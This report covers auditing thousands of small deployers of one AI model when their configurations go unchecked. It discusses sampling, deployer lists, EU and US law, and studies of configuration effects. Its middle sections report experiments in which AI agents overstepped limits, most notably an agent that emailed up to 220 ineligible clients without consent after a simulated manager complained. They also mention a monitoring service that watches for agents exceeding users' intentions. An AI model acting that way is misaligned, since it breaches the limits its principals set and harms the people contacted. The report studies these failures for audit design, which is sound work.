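# Auditing many small deployers of one AI model when their configurations are not inspected

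## One model, thousands of deployers, and settings nobody checks

In an AI audit, someone examines an AI system against a stated standard and reports the result to people who will rely on it. Most audits cover a single model or product. When thousands of small organisations run products on the same model, each sets it up in its own way, and an auditor with a limited budget has to make a statement about all of them after looking closely at a few. Accountants and certification bodies have long dealt with such populations. No adopted scheme appears to exist for organisations that use AI models, and most of the methods an auditor could use come from those older fields.

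### The organisations between the model and the public

A provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, supplies the AI model, usually through a paid interface that lets a customer's software send text and receive an answer. A deployer is an organisation that runs a product or internal tool on a provider's model, and the end user is the person who types the question. There is often a platform or reseller between provider and deployer, either a cloud company such as Amazon, whose Bedrock service offers Anthropic's models, or a small software firm that sells a ready-made chatbot builder.

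*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) gives policymakers in the EU and the UK a similar breakdown of roles. It defines a "downstream developer" as anyone who further trains or otherwise modifies another organisation's model, including by wrapping software around it. "Deployer" in this report is slightly broader, because it also covers organisations that use the model unmodified. The roles can overlap. For example, OpenAI makes the GPT models and also runs the GPT Store, where other people distribute versions they have adapted.

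Platforms matter to an auditor because they can keep the provider from knowing who the deployers are. Anthropic warned in the filing for its stock-market listing that customer verification varies by access channel, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. From 20 November 2026, OpenAI's usage policies require prior authorisation for services that give third parties direct access to its systems, as Infobae's *OpenAI facturó USD 10.000 millones en tres meses* (2026) reported. The rule came with a ban on using ChatGPT's answers to train competing models, so its main purpose is probably to stop copying. It requires resellers to identify themselves to OpenAI, but the dentist or law firm that buys from a reseller may remain unknown to the company.

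### What a configuration contains

The configuration is everything the deployer sets around the model: version, instructions, tools, data sources, filters and human review. For example, a hypothetical chain of twelve pharmacies buys a chatbot for its website from a software firm whose platform runs on a large provider's model. Customers ask it about opening hours and stock, and some ask whether they can take two medicines together. The table shows a typical division of control, though contracts and technical set-ups differ.

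| Part | In the pharmacy chatbot | Who sets it | Who else can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | One dated release of the model | The platform | The provider; the pharmacy only if the platform shows it |
| Instructions | A page of text that restricts the chatbot to shop matters and refers medical questions to a pharmacist | The pharmacy, on top of the platform's template | The platform; the provider's servers, which receive the text with each request |
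| Data sources | Product leaflets and a stock list, from which software copies passages into the request | The pharmacy | The platform; the provider's servers receive only the copied passages |
| Tools | A function that reserves a prescription for collection | The pharmacy and the platform | The provider's servers receive the model's request to use the function, but not what then happens in the pharmacy's system |
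| Filters | A check that blocks answers containing doses | The platform, with a switch for the pharmacy | Nobody at the provider, because the check runs after the answer has left its servers |
| Human review | A pharmacist reads doubtful conversations the next morning | The pharmacy | Nobody outside the pharmacy |

The end user sees the answer but none of these parts. More generally, Neumann and Singh (2026) write in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that each actor can usually see and control only what it manages itself, and that typically no one can observe all the components and how they interact. Williams and colleagues similarly note that a downstream developer knows little about how the provider built the model, and that the provider is unlikely to foresee every modification its customers make.

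Text can pass through a provider's servers without anyone there reading it. In November 2026 Anthropic opened a public test of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a monitoring service for organisations that do not want Anthropic to retain their data. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that the customer stores the conversations in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys, and automated systems search them for patterns of misuse across many requests. Staff at Anthropic and at the cloud companies cannot read them. On Amazon Bedrock, and where Google manages the deployment, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data never leave its environment. When the system finds something suspicious, it writes a case file that contains no prompts or responses, which the customer's security team can retrieve.

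Few twelve-branch pharmacies will use a service of this type, but it shows that large customers are pushing providers toward more automated monitoring and fewer staff who could read a deployer's instructions if an auditor asked. The monitoring looks for attacks and for AI agents that exceed their users' intentions, so it would not flag a pharmacy that has switched off its dose filter.

### Why a test of the model does not describe the product

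Providers and outside researchers test models extensively before and after release. Neumann and Singh argue that a good result does not carry over to every product built on the model because of a "cascade", in which components pass inputs and outputs to one another and their effects accumulate on the way to the user.

They sort a component's effects on a language model or its data into five types. A component can add information, as a document search does, or change how the model processes its input, as instructions and further training do. It can also bring in the user's history and preferences, suppress part of an input or output, or change the answer's format. The pharmacy chatbot has most of these at once. Suppose the leaflet search returns a passage about the adult dose, the instructions require short answers, and a formatting rule cuts everything after the second sentence, including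 the warning about children in the third. Each setting is reasonable, but testing the model by itself would never have produced that answer.

The paper's worked example is a mental health support chatbot that a company offers its staff. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database supplies their recent messages about deadlines and late-night work, and a separate AI service classifies the combined material as a mental health crisis. The company's server then passes a crisis plan to an openly available model, which writes a therapeutic reply. The system has turned a passing remark about stress into a formal report in a high-priority case. The model that wrote the reply followed the plan, and an evaluator who tested only that model could well have given it a good mark.

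Neumann and Singh distinguish two common kinds of audit and find a gap in each. Model audits use standard question sets under controlled conditions, and when they include a component such as a safety filter, they mostly vary that component alone. Application audits examine the finished product from outside, often as a black box. They can detect a failure but often cannot establish which component or organisation caused it. If an auditor finds a harmful answer in the pharmacy's chatbot and cannot tell whether it came from the platform's template or the pharmacy's own instructions, the auditor also cannot tell whether the platform's other customers have the same fault.

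The paper is conceptual. It briefly surveys existing audits, builds its examples by hand, and does not measure how often components combine into a failure that separate tests would miss. It also notes research that weakens its argument, suggesting that the core behaviour of larger models is harder to change, which would limit how far the components around them can reshape the answers. The argument therefore supports the modest conclusion that a model test is evidence about the part all deployers share. Since experiments do show that configuration changes behaviour, an auditor needs further evidence before extending the result to any one product.

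### Why nobody can inspect them all

In the rest of this report, an inspection is a close examination of one deployer's running configuration. There are too many deployers to inspect them all, though that would be the obvious remedy for unchecked settings.

In *The Work Now Within Reach*, OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), put the company's reach at 2.5 million businesses in September 2026. A month earlier, OpenAI (2026) had reported more than two million, double the number a year before. That is a net gain of about a million businesses in a year, or about 2,700 a day.

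Many of these businesses are hardly deployers. The count includes businesses that use any OpenAI product, and a firm that buys ChatGPT accounts for its staff configures very little. In its earlier post on passing one million business customers, OpenAI treated building on its platform as a separate trend from internal adoption. More relevant counts are older or partial. Williams and colleagues cite Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify the models and grew from over 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over the twelve months to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier. The pharmacy chain and most other small deployers would fall far below that threshold. The number of small deployers is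 probably rising quickly as well. Infobae quotes Friar as saying that OpenAI's business with small and medium-sized firms grew more in the quarter to September 2026 than in the previous six quarters combined.

The time needed for one inspection depends heavily on its scope, so it has to be assumed here. If an inspector needs five working days to obtain access, read the instructions and surrounding code, run test conversations and interview whoever reviews the doubtful cases, then inspecting 10,000 deployers would take about 227 inspector-years, at 220 working days a year. Even at one day each, which is optimistic, it would take 45 inspector-years. A team of ten would need four and a half years, and by then most of its early findings would be out of date because the products had changed. If only one in a hundred of OpenAI's 2.5 million businesses were a deployer, there would still be 25,000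 to inspect for that provider alone. Funding the inspections is also a problem, because a small deployer may well spend less on the model in a year than a week of an expert's time costs.

Software will bring these figures down, because an AI agent can quickly read a page of instructions and hold a hundred test conversations. But the agent still needs the deployer's permission and a connection to the running system, and it cannot confirm remotely that a pharmacist actually reads the doubtful conversations each morning. The main constraint would then be access rather than inspectors' hours.

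### How a configuration stays unverified

A configuration is unverified if someone has declared or assumed it but nobody has compared it with the running system. This can happen in several ways, which require different work from the auditor.

Some deployers never declare anything. The pharmacy signed up with the chatbot platform online, and neither the platform nor the provider asked what the chatbot was for. An auditor who has to describe it anyway will assume the platform's default settings, and will be wrong wherever the pharmacy changed them. In such cases, the auditor's task is to find the deployer and get a description.

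Other deployers declare their settings and nobody checks. The pharmacy, for example, states on a form that its dose filter is on. The person who filled in the form may have believed this or copied it from the platform's brochure. An auditor with a thousand such forms knows what deployers say about themselves, but can't know how often the forms are wrong until someone compares some of them with the running systems.

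A configuration that was checked once may have changed since. An inspector might confirm in March that the filter works, and in May the pharmacy might switch it off because customers complain about blocked answers, or the platform might move all its customers to a newer version of the model. The components in use can also change without anyone editing anything. Neumann and Singh point out that components may switch on only for certain inputs, and that AI agents can select their tools while they run, so the chain of components differs from one request to the next. An inspection of such a product covers only the paths the inspector happened to trigger. An auditor needs the date of each check and some record of what has changed since.

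### High stakes, poor settings, and the running example

A dangerous deployment is a high-stakes use whose configuration lacks the safeguards it needs. A use is high-stakes if an error can seriously harm someone, as in health advice, credit or hiring. A recipe website that runs its chatbot without filters or human review is poorly configured, but the worst outcome is ordinarily a bad meal. A clinic's triage assistant is a high-stakes use, but it may have careful instructions, tested filters and a nurse who reads every answer. An auditor needs to consider both the sector and the settings, because looking only at the sector would cast suspicion on the clinic, and scoring only the settings would waste time on the recipe site.

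It is hard to guess how many deployments in a real population are dangerous. Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases of concrete harm from downstream modifications "surprisingly scarce", which they suspect has to do with the difficulty of proving that a particular modification caused the harm. Incident records are therefore weak evidence that dangerous deployments are either rare or common. From here on, an invented population will illustrate what each audit method can and cannot do. Its numbers are not estimates of any real provider's customers.

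In this population, 10,000 deployers use one provider's model. The auditor has flagged 500 of them as high-stakes using information that is cheap to obtain, such as a deployer's registered sector. There are 40 dangerous deployments, 30 of them among the 500 flagged deployers. The auditor can afford 400 inspections.

| | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high-stakes | 30 | 470 | 500 |
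| Not flagged | 10 | 9,490 | 9,500 |
| Total | 40 | 9,960 | 10,000 |

The auditor knows only the right-hand column and the budget. The flag is only a guess about whether a use is high-stakes. Some of the 470 harmless flagged deployers run high-stakes products with proper safeguards, and others run products that are not high-stakes, such as a hospital chatbot that only gives directions to the car park. The ten dangerous deployments outside the flagged group are high-stakes uses that the flag missed. The pharmacy chain could be one of them if the platform's records list it under retail and its dose filter is off.

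Dangerous deployments make up 0.4% of the whole population, 6% of the flagged group and about 0.1% of the rest, or one in 950. The budget covers 4% of all deployers or 80% of the flagged group, but an auditor who spent it all on the flagged group would look at none of the other 9,500 deployers.

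## Deciding what the audit must show and listing the deployers

Using all 400 inspections on the flagged group would suit some purposes and be useless for others. A provider that wants to cut off its most dangerous customers needs to identify them, while a regulator deciding whether to write new rules needs a rate for all deployers. The auditor therefore has to decide what the audit must show, then find out which deployers exist, before choosing which ones to inspect.

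### Four claims that need different designs

| Claim | In the running example | How to choose the 400 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| How common a fault is | "About 0.4% of deployers are dangerous" | At random from the whole list | The sample would contain one or two dangerous deployments on average, so the margin is wide |
| Whether the group stays under a set limit | "Fewer than 1% are dangerous" | At random, with the limit fixed beforehand | The group can pass while all 40 dangerous deployments keep running |
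| Whether every member passes | "None of the 10,000 is dangerous" | No choice of 400 is enough | One failure disproves the claim, but 400 passes leave 9,600 deployers unexamined |
| Which members are dangerous | A list of names | Wherever the danger seems likeliest | The result gives no rate for the whole population |

A limit also requires a rule for inconclusive results. Suppose the limit is 1% and the inspection results are consistent with a true rate above or below it. The group fails if it has to prove that it is under the limit, but passes if the auditor has to prove that it is over. A small sample favours whichever side does not carry the burden of proof, so the contract should assign that burden before the first inspection.

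An auditor can come closest to a claim about every member by examining a control that applies to all of them, such as a platform's dose filter that customers cannot switch off. Even then, the claim covers only that safeguard.

Searching for dangerous deployments gives the most useful results for the people at risk, but the least useful for estimating how common such deployments are. If the auditor inspects 400 of the 500 flagged deployers, chosen at random, it will find 24 dangerous ones on average, compared with one or two in a random sample of the same size from the whole population. But 24 out of 400 is 6%, which is fifteen times the rate among all deployers. The auditor can split the budget between a search and a random sample, provided the report keeps the two results separate.

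### What counts as one deployment

Any rate the audit reports depends on what "deployer" means, which might be a company, a product, or one configuration on one date. Suppose the pharmacy chain runs five products on the model: the website chatbot, a telephone line, a staff rota assistant, a tool that sorts job applications and another that drafts letters to suppliers. Only the chatbot is dangerous, because its dose filter is off. Counting companies gives one dangerous deployer out of one, while counting products gives one out of five. If each of the twelve branches keeps its own chatbot settings and the filter is off in three of them, counting configurations gives three out of 16.

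Whether the audit counts companies or products can change the verdict on a whole group. In the running example every deployer runs one product, so the two counts are the same. If 1,000 of the 10,000 companies ran five products each and the rest still ran one, there would be 14,000 products. Forty dangerous products in 40 different companies would then be 0.40% of companies but 0.29% of products. A group with a limit of 0.3% would fail if the audit counted companies and pass if it counted products.

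The unit also affects each product's chance of being inspected. An auditor might pick 400 companies at random and inspect one product at each. A product at a single-product company then has a 4% chance of selection, while a product at a five-product company has a 0.8% chance. The auditor has to correct for this when calculating the results or inspect all five products, at five times the cost.

The most practical unit to audit is one configuration of one product on one date, filed under the company that runs it. Companies switch safeguards on or off for each configuration, and filing the records this way still lets the auditor report by company if the client prefers.

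The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, attaches its duties to an "AI system". *The EU AI Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, argues that official guidance does not settle where one system ends and the next begins. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems classify several systems within a more complex one as a single system, so the pharmacy's chatbot, leaflet search and filter would probably be classified together.

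The Act's transitional rules group systems more broadly. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, provides that once one unit of a high-risk system is lawfully on the market, other units of the same type and model share its grace period as long as the design does not change. The law might therefore treat the chatbots of a thousand pharmacies on one platform as a single type, even though an auditor concerned with the filter switch would have a thousand configurations to consider.

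### Where a list of deployers can come from

The sampling frame is the list from which the auditor draws the sample. A deployer missing from it cannot be selected, however large the sample. Nobody publishes a complete list of the organisations using a given model, so the auditor has to build the frame from partial sources.

| Source | What one entry is | Whom it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's customer records | An account with access to the model | Organisations that buy through a reseller or cloud company, and users of downloaded models |
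| Cloud and app marketplaces | A product on offer | Internal tools, custom-built products and, usually, the buyers |
| Public registers | A system or use that someone reported | Organisations with no duty to register, and those that ignore the duty |
| Insurers' books | A policyholder | Uninsured firms, and firms whose insurer never asked about AI |
| Web scans | A website with a visible chatbot | Internal tools, telephone services and anything behind a login |

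Customer records are the best starting point for a paid model, but they list accounts rather than products. One company may hold several accounts, and one account may belong to a platform whose customers, such as the pharmacy chain, the provider does not know. The obvious remedy is to ask each reseller for its customer list, but the reseller may regard that list as its most valuable secret.

Web scans and published announcements have a different problem, because a product's public description often does not identify the model. In *Ecosystem Graphs*, Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues (2024) tried to map the supply chain of large AI models using research papers, company blogs, social media, press coverage and checked contributions from outsiders. By 2024 their database held 359 models but only 97 applications. They found that many products were marketed as using generative AI, or a named company's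 models, without specifying which model.

The database deliberately includes only entries that were prominent, influential or representative of a wider class, and it merges close variants into one entry. This suits a study of the industry, but an auditor looking for small deployers needs the obscure entries and the variants.

Deployers are harder to list when anyone can download the model. An organisation that runs such a model on its own computers needs no account with the developer and sends the developer no traffic. Download counts do not help much, since one company may download a model ten times and another may copy it from a colleague. Bommasani and colleagues put the number of models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing them, at more than 150,000. For these models, the auditor has to start with a list of possible deployers, such as clinics or lenders, and ask each one what it uses.

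Comparing two incomplete lists of deployers gives a rough estimate of how many are missing from them. The method is borrowed from wildlife counts and census checks. Suppose the provider's records name 8,000 deployers, and a separate web scan finds 500, of which 400 are also in the records. The records then seem to cover about 80% of deployers, which suggests a total of 8,000 ÷ 0.8 = 10,000. The estimate assumes that being on one list makes a deployer neither more nor less likely to be on the other. Resellers' customers probably break that assumption, because many run public chatbots that a scan can find, yet are missing from the provider's records. This pushes the estimate too high. Internal tools bought through a reseller appear on neither list, which pushes it too low.

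If 2,000 deployers remain unlisted, the audit's result applies only to the 8,000 on the list, and auditors should state this limit in the report. Unlisted deployers may well be worse than listed ones, since a firm that avoids registers may also avoid spending money on safeguards.

### Proposals to make providers say whom they serve

To fill this gap, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, recommend that providers disclose whom they serve their models to, or at least enough for outside researchers to study the effects. They are concerned with fairness, which they think nobody can judge without knowing where a model is used. They count sites that share other people's models as providers, so the proposal would also reach some users of downloadable models. They accept that disclosure does not guarantee accountability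 and can expose sensitive information.

Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, want companies to share similar information with regulators, sorted by sector, location and type of application. They wrote in June 2024 that such information was available only through high-level surveys and online activity, and that the companies hosting the models were reluctant to share it for competition and privacy reasons. As a precedent, they cite payment card companies, which continuously send anonymised payment data to the UK's Office for National Statistics.

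That precedent would support a table of deployers by sector, which would help an auditor decide how many inspections to make in each sector. But anonymised data contain no names, so the auditor could not tell which deployers to inspect. A workable compromise might be for the provider to keep the list, draw the sample under the auditor's supervision and pass on only the selected names. The auditor would then need a way to confirm that the list was complete.

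### An agency that missed a pilot in its own inventory

An organisation can leave out an important AI use even when it lists only its own. US federal agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, but the Small Business Administration (SBA), which runs loan programmes for small firms, published none for 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. Its first inventory, released in March 2026, listed seven uses. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, also obtained an unpublished list from 2024. FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds* reported that this list contained 21 uses, and officials said that all of them had been retired, paused or never deployed.

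FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* reports that in September 2026 the SBA's inspector general found a pilot missing from the agency's new inventory. The SBA had signed a $300,000 contract in January with Palantir, a data-analysis company, for the pilot, which was meant to detect fraud in pandemic loans. In July, SBA's *News release 26-74* (2026) had already announced a new phase of the work, using AI to find leads and support criminal enforcement.

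The inspector general believed the pilot was "high-impact", the government's category for uses with serious consequences for people. SBA managers disagreed, even though the model could flag a loan as fraudulent. The agency still accepted all six recommendations, including one to set up a process for recording every use of AI.

Timing may explain part of the omission, since the inventory was for 2025 and the contract dates from January 2026. A list updated once a year will miss some new uses for months. Comparing the inventory with contract records would have revealed the omission, and an auditor can likewise check private deployers' lists against invoices from AI companies.

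Disagreement over what counts as high-stakes is harder to fix. If an auditor asks deployers whether their use is high-stakes, they will give their own opinion, and the pharmacy may sincerely answer no. It is better to ask what the product does and what happens to a customer if it gives a wrong answer, and then decide whether the use is high-stakes.

### Who can demand a list or enter a deployer

A private auditor cannot compel access, so it relies on consent or contract, usually through the provider's terms, a platform's conditions, an insurance policy or a group certification scheme. If a deployer refuses, the auditor can only report the refusal.

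Public authorities in the EU have been in a stronger position since 2 August 2026, when market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products, received their powers under the AI Act. The EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance lets these authorities demand information about a product's supply chain and distribution, make unannounced on-site inspections and obtain samples under a cover identity. But Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) points out that enforcement can begin only where a member state has set up its authority. It is also doubtful that the supply-chain power would yield a model provider's complete customer list, since it exists to check whether particular products comply.

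The Commission's AI Office can also compel information, carry out inspections and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). But its exclusive supervision covers only systems whose maker also built the underlying model and those that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. National authorities still supervise deployers outside the provider's own corporate group. If the 10,000 deployers were spread across the EU, no single authority would supervise them all.

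Registration will give an auditor only a partial list of deployers. Providers will have to enter high-risk systems in an EU database. They will also have to register systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses that they conclude are not high-risk. The 2026 changes shortened this second type of entry but kept it, so an auditor can still use it to look for optimistic self-assessments. The only deployers that have to register their use are public bodies and those acting for them, so a private clinic or lender using a registered system does not appear.

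Deployers' main duties, which have not yet taken effect, are to follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs. Some, including lenders that score customers' credit, must also assess the effects on people's rights and notify the authority of the result, which will create a partial list of deployers. These duties apply from 2 December 2027 for the Act's listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, with a separate rule for public authorities. Small firms get simpler paperwork but no general exemption.

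"High-risk" in the Act is also narrower than "high-stakes" in this report. A shop chatbot that answers questions about medicines would probably not be high-risk under the Act unless it counted as a medical device.

Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to make clear to people that they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. A web scan for these notices can help find deployers, though it will miss the firms that ignore the rule. The Act places the duty on a system's "provider", a term that includes an organisation that develops a chatbot and offers it under its own brand, so the pharmacy chain may legally be a provider as well as a deployer.

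In the United States, duties vary by state, and none of the following laws gives an auditor a list of deployers. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate, requires them to notify workers, and covers firms with as few as one employee. Texas's AI law, also in force since January 2026, lets the state's attorney general demand information about a system after a complaint. California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, require employers with five or more staff to keep records from automated decision tools for four years.

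Colorado's AI Act of 2024, as first passed, exempted many deployers with fewer than 50 employees from its requirements for risk programmes and impact assessments. The legislature postponed the act in 2025, so anyone relying on it has to check the current text. Such an exemption removes the paperwork for small deployers, the ones an auditor already knows least about.

### New York City's hiring law

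New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, relies on deployers to identify themselves. It covers employers of any size that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotion, but creates no register of them. These employers must obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The rules cover a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and the employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer with neither document on its website may use no such tool, may consider its tool exempt or may be ignoring the law, and an outsider cannot tell which. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for this.

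Complaints did not fill the gap. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) found that the city agency in charge received only two between July 2023 and June 2025, which is unsurprising because applicants rarely know that software has ranked them. The agency also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance at the same companies. The 32 companies were not a random sample of the city's employers, so neither figure gives a non-compliance rate for all of them.

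## Are the deployers alike enough to be judged together?

An auditor with a list of deployers can inspect some and draw conclusions about the rest, but how widely those conclusions apply depends on what causes the failures. If the cause is something the deployers share, such as the model or a platform's template, a handful of inspections covers everyone who shares it. If the cause is each deployer's own settings, inspecting a few tells the auditor little about the others. An auditor who passes or fails a whole group based on a few members is assuming that failures come mainly from what the members share.

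Suppose a thousand pharmacies use the same chatbot platform. If the platform's shared template contains a broken dose filter, the auditor will find the fault at the first pharmacy. But if each pharmacy has its own switch and one in ten has turned the filter off, there is a 35% chance that ten pharmacies picked at random will all have it on. An auditor who then passed the whole group would be wrong about a hundred pharmacies.

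### The same agent with and without a written purpose

The most direct evidence on small deployers comes from *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026), an experiment that kept the model fixed and changed the instructions. The experiment simulated a Hong Kong asset manager with 38 staff, no security function and a compliance consultant who came in two days a month. An AI agent running on DeepSeek's deepseek-chat model could search a database of 415 invented contacts, look up portfolios, open documents and send emails, which were only logged. Its task was to send quarterly performance updates to existing clients who were professional investors and had consented to marketing.

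One version of the instructions stated the task and these three conditions in one sentence. The other said only that the agent "helps the team with client communications and quarterly reporting". A simulated manager then complained, in up to six messages, that too few people were receiving the update. The manager never gave permission to contact anyone ineligible. In the main comparison, 14 of the 415 contacts were eligible.

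| Instructions | Manager's complaints | Runs that searched beyond the eligible group | Runs that emailed people beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions written down | None | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Conditions written down | Three | 15 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Conditions written down | Six | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Conditions left out | Six | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Four controls added | Six | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

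The paper's abstract compares 2 breaches in 15 with 13 in 15, but the lower figure comes from the runs with three complaints. At equal pressure the comparison is 4 in 15 (27%) against 13 in 15 (87%), which is still a large effect. If the written conditions made no difference, a gap at least this wide would occur about once in 400 repetitions, by Fisher's exact test (a standard check for small counts).

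In the worst run, the agent emailed 220 people. Voroshilov reports that 94% of them had no demonstrable consent, but the paper's own count is 131 people, or 60%. The 94% figure matches the share who were ineligible for any reason.

The firm's records also affected which rule the agent broke. In one version of the database, the agent dropped the professional investor condition and kept the consent condition. In another, where dropping the investor condition would have added only 11 people, it dropped the consent condition in all 15 runs. Two firms with the same model and instructions could therefore break different laws because their customer lists differ, and an auditor who compared only their instructions would judge them alike.

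The four controls were a purpose statement repeated at every turn, a search tool that refused ineligible records, a log, and a check before each email. Voroshilov calls each control except the log sufficient by itself, but only the email check was tested without the purpose statement and the search tool, and the log was running too. The check blocked every ineligible email. A platform could build such a check into all its customers' products, and an auditor could then test it once for the whole group.

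The paper's subtitle attributes compliance to deployment practice over model capability, but the experiment barely compares models. The only other model was OpenAI's older gpt-4o, which was run twice without written conditions. Both runs hit the step limit, one after emailing 28 ineligible people. The experiment also covers only one invented firm and one task, and it did not test the vague instructions without pressure. Voroshilov wrote the manager's messages, scored the results alone and has a commercial interest in AI governance advice. He describes the result as proof that the failure can happen and makes no claim about how often it does. For an auditor, it shows that two deployers of the same model can differ in compliance because of one missing sentence.

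### Experiments that vary the model as well

*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) supports the same point with more models. It tested agents on 300 risky cases, 60 for each model. Without a written policy, the agents broke the rules in 95.3% of cases, with rates for individual models ranging only from 90% to 98.3%. With the policy added to their instructions, they still broke the rules in 40.7% of cases, and the effect was inconsistent. In these tests, the instructions mattered far more than the choice of model.

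The same text can also have opposite effects on different models. *SOCpilot* (2026) tested AI assistance with security incidents by running two models on 200 incidents each, with and without a written policy. The policy greatly increased violations by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and slightly reduced them for GPT-5.2, though the reduction was barely distinguishable from chance. An auditor should therefore not assume that instructions tested on one version of a model still work after the provider moves its customers to a new one.

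Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, found that the choice of model affected accuracy more than the set-up did. He ran six document tasks from financial services on four models, each in three set-ups: plain, with required citations and confidence ratings, and with an additional self-checking pass. On the task of reconciling account balances, accuracy ranged from 0.319 to 0.986 depending on the model, although three of the four scored above 0.9. The more elaborate set-ups brought no detectable gain in accuracy, though Ahuja calls this comparison underpowered. They did change how much output a person had to review to keep errors within 1%, from all of it with the plain version to 49% when the tool cited sources and stated its confidence.

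Deployers can also make the same mistake independently. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) classified failures reported by users of downloadable models. Faults in the computing environment or in the user's own configuration accounted for 74% of the failures for Llama models, 73% for Qwen and 58% for DeepSeek. Most of these were crashes or malfunctions, so they are poor evidence about dangerous deployments. They do show that many people who follow the same confusing set-up steps can end up with the same fault in their own settings.

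### How much instructions differ between products

In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) audited the system prompts of 88 commercial AI products. A system prompt is the set of instructions a developer places before every conversation. They sorted individual instructions into eight areas, including privacy, truthfulness and the handling of unsafe requests, and marked each as protecting users or working against them. An AI model proposed the labels, six trained annotators screened them, and three experts made the final decisions. An instruction counted as problematic only if all three experts agreed.

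All but one of the products had at least one protective instruction, but only 21 (23.9%) covered all eight areas, and 34 (38.6%) contained at least one problematic instruction. About 40% had no instructions on unsafe requests. Organisations differed widely. Anthropic's products averaged 62.3 protective entries each, while those of Venice, which offers a less restricted chatbot, averaged 2.0 protective entries and 3.0 problematic ones.

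Two deployers that wrote their instructions a year apart may also have little in common, because the average number of protective entries rose from 15.0 in 2024 to 38.4 by late 2025. The products with the worst balance of protective to problematic instructions all had prompts under four kilobytes, roughly a page or two of text. Many small deployers probably write prompts of that length.

These figures are weak evidence of how much the deployers of a single model differ. The 88 products run on different companies' models, and many come from the model makers, with several versions of one product counted separately. The prompts come from public collections of leaked or disclosed texts, which Lin and colleagues acknowledge may not be representative. The paper also gives conflicting totals, 3,249 instructions in its abstract and 2,420 labelled entries in its data section. Most importantly, the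 researchers read the instructions but did not test the products. A product with 60 protective sentences in its prompt may behave much like one with ten if the model already does most of what those sentences require.

### Why customised chatbots mostly fail like their base model

By contrast, *Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025) suggests that most violations come from the underlying model. The researchers put the same test questions to 688 chatbots that users had customised in OpenAI's GPT Store and to GPT-4, the model beneath them, and got the same verdict in 93% of cases.

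This may be consistent with the small-firm experiment because the failures are of different kinds. Whether a model writes a student's essay depends largely on how its developer trained it, but it has no information about which clients a firm has decided to email unless someone provides it. Similarly, the pharmacy chatbot's general tendency to discuss doses is probably much the same across the platform, but each pharmacy determines whether the filter is on and the leaflets are current.

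The tests also differed. Rodriguez and colleagues asked each chatbot five direct questions and failed it if any answer broke the rules, so a chatbot that failed once got the same verdict as one that failed five times. Voroshilov's agent had tools, contradictory records and an impatient manager, so the missing conditions had more chances to matter.

Even when 93% of customised chatbots get the same result as their base model, the rest may include the deployments an auditor most wants to find. Of the 688 chatbots, 34 (about 5%) failed only in their customised form. Another 14 passed while the base model failed, so some of the 34 may also be due to chance variation between runs. In the running example, the 40 dangerous deployments are only 0.4% of the population, so a group could contain all 40 and still match its base model almost everywhere.

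### When differences between sites are partly noise

An auditor who tests several deployers will always see some spread in the results, even if the deployers are identical. That spread can be hard to interpret, as a study of hospitals shows. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) compares two conventional statistical models, not language models, that predict whether intensive-care patients will die. Adu Bonsu trained both on one critical-care database and tested them on another covering 208 hospitals, 145 of which had at least 50 patients in the test data.

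His vulnerability index combines how much the two models differ in performance with how many patients die. The performance measure, AUC, is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. The index is

V = 0.25D + 0.25S + 0.5DS,

where D is the gap between the two AUCs divided by 0.30, and S = 1 − e^(−3 × death rate). Across the 145 hospitals, V ranged from 0.032 to 0.394.

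The index, V, is not a failure rate for one shared model. At a hospital where 10% of patients die, V is 0.065 even if the two models perform equally well, so part of the range reflects sicker patients. For V to reach 0.394 at the same hospital, the AUC gap would have to be about 0.26. With 50 patients and five deaths, much of a gap that size could be due to chance, and this is especially likely for the highest of 145 such estimates. The paper gives no margins of error for individual hospitals. In its simulations of groups of 25 patients with no real gap, the test detected a gap in 60.6% of trials.

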